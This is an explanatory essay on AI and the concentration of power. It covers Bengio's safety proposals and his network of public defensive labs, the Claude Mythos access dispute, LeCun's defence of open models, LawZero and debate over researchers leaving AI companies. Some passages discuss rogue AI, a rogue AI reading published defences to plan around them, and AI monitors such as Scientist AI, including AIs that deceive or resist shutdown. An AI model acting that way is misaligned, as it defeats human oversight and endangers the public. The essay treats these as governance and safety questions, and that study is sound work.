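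|---|---|
| Average severity, without new precautions | 3.47 out of 5 |
| Probability of catastrophic harm, without new precautions | 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1–24.8%) |
| Probability of catastrophic harm, with precautions | 11% |
| Participants who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, but negligibly below the top three risks, which all scored 3.49. It ranked second among the experts' top concerns, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Every participant could choose their top concerns from all 24 risks, so specialists in power centralisation did not decide that ranking alone.

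The 18% covers more than the chance that AI will destroy democracy. The category was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which includes economic inequality. Catastrophic harm could mean the collapse of democracy worldwide, more than a million deaths, or a financial loss of over $100 billion. An AI monopoly that overcharged its customers by that amount might qualify even if elections remained fair.

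The experts may also have been too pessimistic. Some had volunteered for the study, and people who study AI risks are probably more worried about them than other AI experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Power centralisation was also one of the risks where participants disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

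It was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions. One participant said this was because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it, which creates "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone".

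## How safety rules could concentrate power, and what Bengio proposes instead

In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio raised the dilemma that rules keeping dangerous AI from most people leave it in the hands of a few. In his *Journal of Democracy* essay, he acknowledged that licensing and limits on open release could harm democracy in this way. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so such rules could protect those that already lead.

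Safety tests could also favour established companies. In his December 2023 Senate statement, Bengio proposed that developers prove a potentially dangerous system safe before they fully train or deploy it, as drug companies must do for a new medicine. An established company can spread the cost of that proof over more customers than a newcomer can. Bengio would apply the strictest controls only to models trained with a lot of computing power, which would spare most small developers. But a company trying to catch up with the leaders probably needs to train a model with that much computing power.

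He also wanted regulators to have a one-way off-switch for frontier systems, because a company might refuse to turn off a dangerous AI that was making money. "One-way" presumably means the regulator could stop a system but not restart or redirect it. A government that took over the regulator would then not automatically control the AI, though it could still threaten to shut down a company that refused to help it.

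### Who got Claude Mythos

This problem can arise even without a law. On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public, according to the World Economic Forum's *Anthropic’s Mythos moment* (2026). The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Criminals could have used the same ability to break into critical systems, so Anthropic first gave the model to a small group of firms that could use it to fix their software.

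Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, that these firms were all American technology companies. Anthropic alone had chosen them. The Bank of England pressed Anthropic to let British banks use Mythos, and European regulators and executives complained that they had no access and did not fully understand how many weaknesses Mythos had found.

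In an interview with Nolan, Bengio objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He asked for an agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, to oversee such decisions. The phrase "concentration of power" in the article is Nolan's, but it fits Bengio's complaint. Anthropic had a safety reason for the restriction, but the restriction also let the company decide which banks and governments could protect themselves first.

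Anthropic's control over who could use AI this capable was limited, however, and lasted about two months. The White House was already arranging for federal agencies to use a version of the model, while the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic and had declared the company a supply-chain threat. The control ended on 9 June, when Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

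An agency would change who makes such decisions, but might not give more people access. An American regulator could also put American firms first. Bengio told Nolan that oversight had to be international and include an agreement with China. In October he was among 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

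### LeCun's case for open models

Bengio's fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun thinks restricting open models is the greater danger to democracy. In posts on X in October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that if regulation ended open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI platforms, and through them most of the information people see. He accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to suit themselves, and said Bengio's and Hinton's warnings were helping them.

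LeCun's employer released open-weight models, so it stood to lose from limits on them, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from a newspaper or an opposition party, and its users can change it if they dislike how it answers.

The accusation about motives is weaker. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but safety rules proposed by people who sincerely fear AI can still shut out competitors.

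In the Senate statement, Bengio said that a regulator, not a company's chief executive, should decide whether a powerful frontier model may be open-sourced. His main reason was that nobody can keep track of a model once it is on countless machines, which also makes democratic oversight much harder. Safety training does not solve this, because users can undo it. Researchers easily removed the protections from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. In 2026 he told Nolan that open models could become a greater danger than Mythos for the same reason, although he still said that open systems offer transparency and democratic benefits.

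The strongest point in Bengio's favour is that a regulator can approve a model later but cannot recall one that is already public. A delay also does less harm when open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, because the public soon gets something similar. But his answer only moves the decision from a company to a government, and LeCun's worry still applies if that government wants to control what people read. Bengio therefore needs a way to spread control of the closed systems too.

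### A network of public labs

Bengio's solution, set out most fully in the 2023 essay, is a network of research labs that would build defensive AI to protect people from rogue AI. He wanted several labs in different democracies. If a political crisis turned one of them into a dictatorship, the others would have comparable AI and could keep it in check. The labs would need several governments' cooperation to deploy their defences, because computer viruses cross borders.

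The labs would share results so that none got far ahead. If one lab produced a rogue AI, that AI would face several others at least as capable. Bengio also thought that sharing would speed up research, as long as each lab pursued its own approach. He compared the labs to the academic groups that developed deep learning, which competed but built on one another's work.

Bengio wanted non-profits because investors would expect a company to increase its market share and keep valuable discoveries to itself. A company might also choose a more dangerous design because it sells better. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses.

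Governments would provide most of the money, but the labs would be independent of them. A government might otherwise use the AI against other countries or its own political opponents, and a single authority over all the labs would be a single point of failure. The rules would forbid the labs from using AI to seek military or economic dominance, which Bengio feared would start an arms race. If the labs found safe uses for their discoveries, such as in medicine, they would share these with universities and companies.

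An umbrella organisation would coordinate the labs, set their safety standards and perhaps pool some of their money and computing power. Democracies would negotiate the funding together, so that no single donor could attach its own conditions. Bengio proposed linking the organisation to a global institution such as the United Nations so that a few rich countries would not gain power at the expense of poorer ones.

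It is unclear who would enforce the ban on dominance. Bengio expected the labs to work closely with member countries' security services, which would help deploy the defences. Those services have good reasons to want a military advantage, and a defensive AI that understands cyberattacks well enough to stop them could probably also launch them. A host government could also seize the data centres on its territory, regardless of the lab's statutes. The existence of other labs might deter it, since the seizure would not give it a monopoly.

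States have rarely agreed to share control of something as valuable as advanced AI. In his October 2026 letter to AI researchers, Bengio recalled that the United States offered in 1946 to place the atomic bomb under international control, but that an arms race ended the plan within a year.

### What five labs would change

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the network could gain. Suppose that each lab has a 10% chance of producing a rogue AI, independently of the others. If only one lab exists, then 10% of the time there is a rogue AI and nobody to oppose it. If there are five, the probability that all of them fail is

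0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 0.001%,

so at least one defender almost always remains. But more labs also mean more chances of an accident. The probability that at least one fails is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

The network makes a rogue AI about four times as likely but adds defenders, so its value depends on how often they stop it. If the remaining AIs stop a rogue one with probability *s*, the chance that one gets through is about 0.41 × (1 − *s*). This is lower than the single lab's 10% only if *s* is above roughly 0.76. Bengio hoped that equal ability would be enough, and it may be for cyberattacks if the defenders can repair software quickly. It might not be for a biological weapon, since an attacker has to succeed only once and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute.

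The labs' failures may not be independent either, because they would share their methods. Suppose that each lab's total risk is still 10%, but there is a 2% chance that a flaw in a shared method makes all five fail at once. The chance that no defender remains would then be at least 2%, which is 2,000 times the chance in the first calculation. Even labs that share nothing might fail together, since the 2026 Safety Report noted that separately developed models may have the same weaknesses. The different approaches Bengio wants would help, but the labs would have to keep them different while learning from one another.

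Several companies already build frontier AI, so a single lab isn't the real alternative either. Five public labs would create more places where something could go wrong, unless they replaced some of the companies' work. To justify this risk, they would have to do what the companies mostly don't, such as share their discoveries and make defence their only mission.

### Secret research and public oversight

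Bengio wanted the labs to keep many of their defensive methods confidential, along with any advances in AI capabilities, because a rogue AI could read whatever they published online and plan around it. He expected people to build rogue AIs from the latest published research, and he wanted the defensive AIs to be smarter than those. If the labs succeeded, they would control some of the most capable AI in the world, and the public would not know how capable it was.

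This is uncomfortably close to the private AI development that he and Stix later warned about. The network would have a public mission and no shareholders, but citizens could not easily check whether it kept to that mission.

In the Senate statement, Bengio proposed a governing board that could include civil society groups, independent academics and representatives of other countries. The board could inspect secret work on the public's behalf, much as parliamentary committees oversee intelligence agencies. Voters would still have to trust its members. A broader board would be better for democracy, but it would also give more people access to research they could leak.

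The labs could still publish a good deal of information without helping attackers much, including who has access to their systems, how much computing power they use and what accidents they have had. The 400 scientists similarly asked in their letter for AI breaches across the industry to be made public, Nichols reported. The hardest case is a flaw that a lab has found but cannot yet fix, because the public and attackers both have a strong interest in knowing about it.

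### LawZero

Governments have not built the network. The closest thing to it so far is LawZero, which Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to monitor other AIs and block dangerous actions. According to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, Scientist AI will have no memory or goals. An AI without goals should be less likely to deceive people or resist being switched off.

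LawZero started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by the time it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero (LawZero, 2026). The full amount is about US$216 million, and the two governments will share the cost, according to The Korea Times. LawZero will use the money to open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada, as Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

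This is a lot of money for a research non-profit but little for frontier AI. It is only slightly more than the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and training costs have risen steeply since. LawZero may not need a frontier model of its own if a smaller system can monitor larger ones. The 2023 plan is more demanding, because it requires defensive AIs at least as capable as the rogue ones.

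LawZero, a safety lab, matches the proposal in being a non-profit with public money from two democracies. But its Montreal headquarters and Berlin office are one lab under one management, so they don't provide the independent approaches Bengio wanted, or a second lab to take over if the first fails. There is also no umbrella organisation linked to the UN. LawZero could later become the first member of the kind of network Bengio proposed.

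LawZero's funders also have their own aims. LawZero has said that its non-profit structure protects it from market and government pressure, but most of its known funding now comes from governments. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would help ensure that people build AI "on Canadian terms", Soltys reported. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025), the two governments stressed the importance of "commercial champions capable of competing globally". The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes a shared commitment to "sovereign" AI.

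These statements concern the countries' wider cooperation and don't show that either government interferes with LawZero. Wanting to depend less on American companies is different from wanting to dominate others, and Bengio has urged Europe to build its own AI. But he wanted to keep such national and commercial interests out of the labs' mission. Because there are two funders, neither can set the terms alone, although either could withdraw a large part of the money.

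### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

LawZero also needs staff, and many suitable candidates work for the companies Bengio criticises. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), a letter that the news site Transformer published on 8 October, he asked them to leave. He conceded that they have real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model.

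Bengio considered two arguments for continuing the race. One is that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, before China does. The other is that each American company believes it must get there before its competitors because only it would use the technology morally. "I reject these arguments," Bengio wrote, because neither the countries nor the companies are prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, it matters less who wins, since the winner could not control the resulting AI.

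Bengio's objection in the letter is about safety, but it also matters for democracy, because a company that trusts only itself with advanced AI has a reason to seek the kind of lead he has warned about since 2023, even if its intentions are good. The letter is also a recruitment appeal. Bengio wrote that LawZero and similar groups lack time "and people like you", so he has an interest in the response, though the letter shows no financial one.

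Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and described a fatalism among colleagues who stayed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that some of them agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Antonin (2026) in *Good people refuse to do bad things*. Hubinger wrote this a month before Bengio's letter. His example shows that someone can accept most of Bengio's premises and still stay at Anthropic.

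In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the blogger Nicholas Decker defends the opposite view, that some market concentration makes AI safer. He argues that a company can take costly precautions, such as delaying a risky model, only if it has a lead over its competitors and some market power. He adds that if the leaders paused now, less careful companies would catch up and take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

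Scott Alexander, who rejected the claim that safety warnings are a corporate plot, also opposes a strategy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness (SURA). In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he writes that he would prefer a pause that includes governments or, failing that, one among the companies that care most about alignment. If both fail, he wants to keep open the option of these companies building dangerous AI first and using their lead to make it safer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this comes down to "we are the good guys". In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

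Decker's and Alexander's case requires the careful companies to have a lead and use it for safety work. Both conditions are open to doubt because several leading labs are close in capability. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for the independent AI evaluator METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

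But when a researcher resigns, the company may continue at the same speed with less safety work. In that case, Bengio's advice would make things worse unless the researcher does more good elsewhere, for example through publicity. Antonin wrote that Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views and that lawmakers suddenly called for regulation. Later resignations will probably attract less attention.

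Staying also has limits. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff see risks before anyone else but need the freedom to work on them with outside experts. Their dismissal shows that an employer can take away the access that makes staying worthwhile. Hundreds of people are harder to dismiss at once, and 394 OpenAI employees have signed a petition to slow frontier development while still working there.
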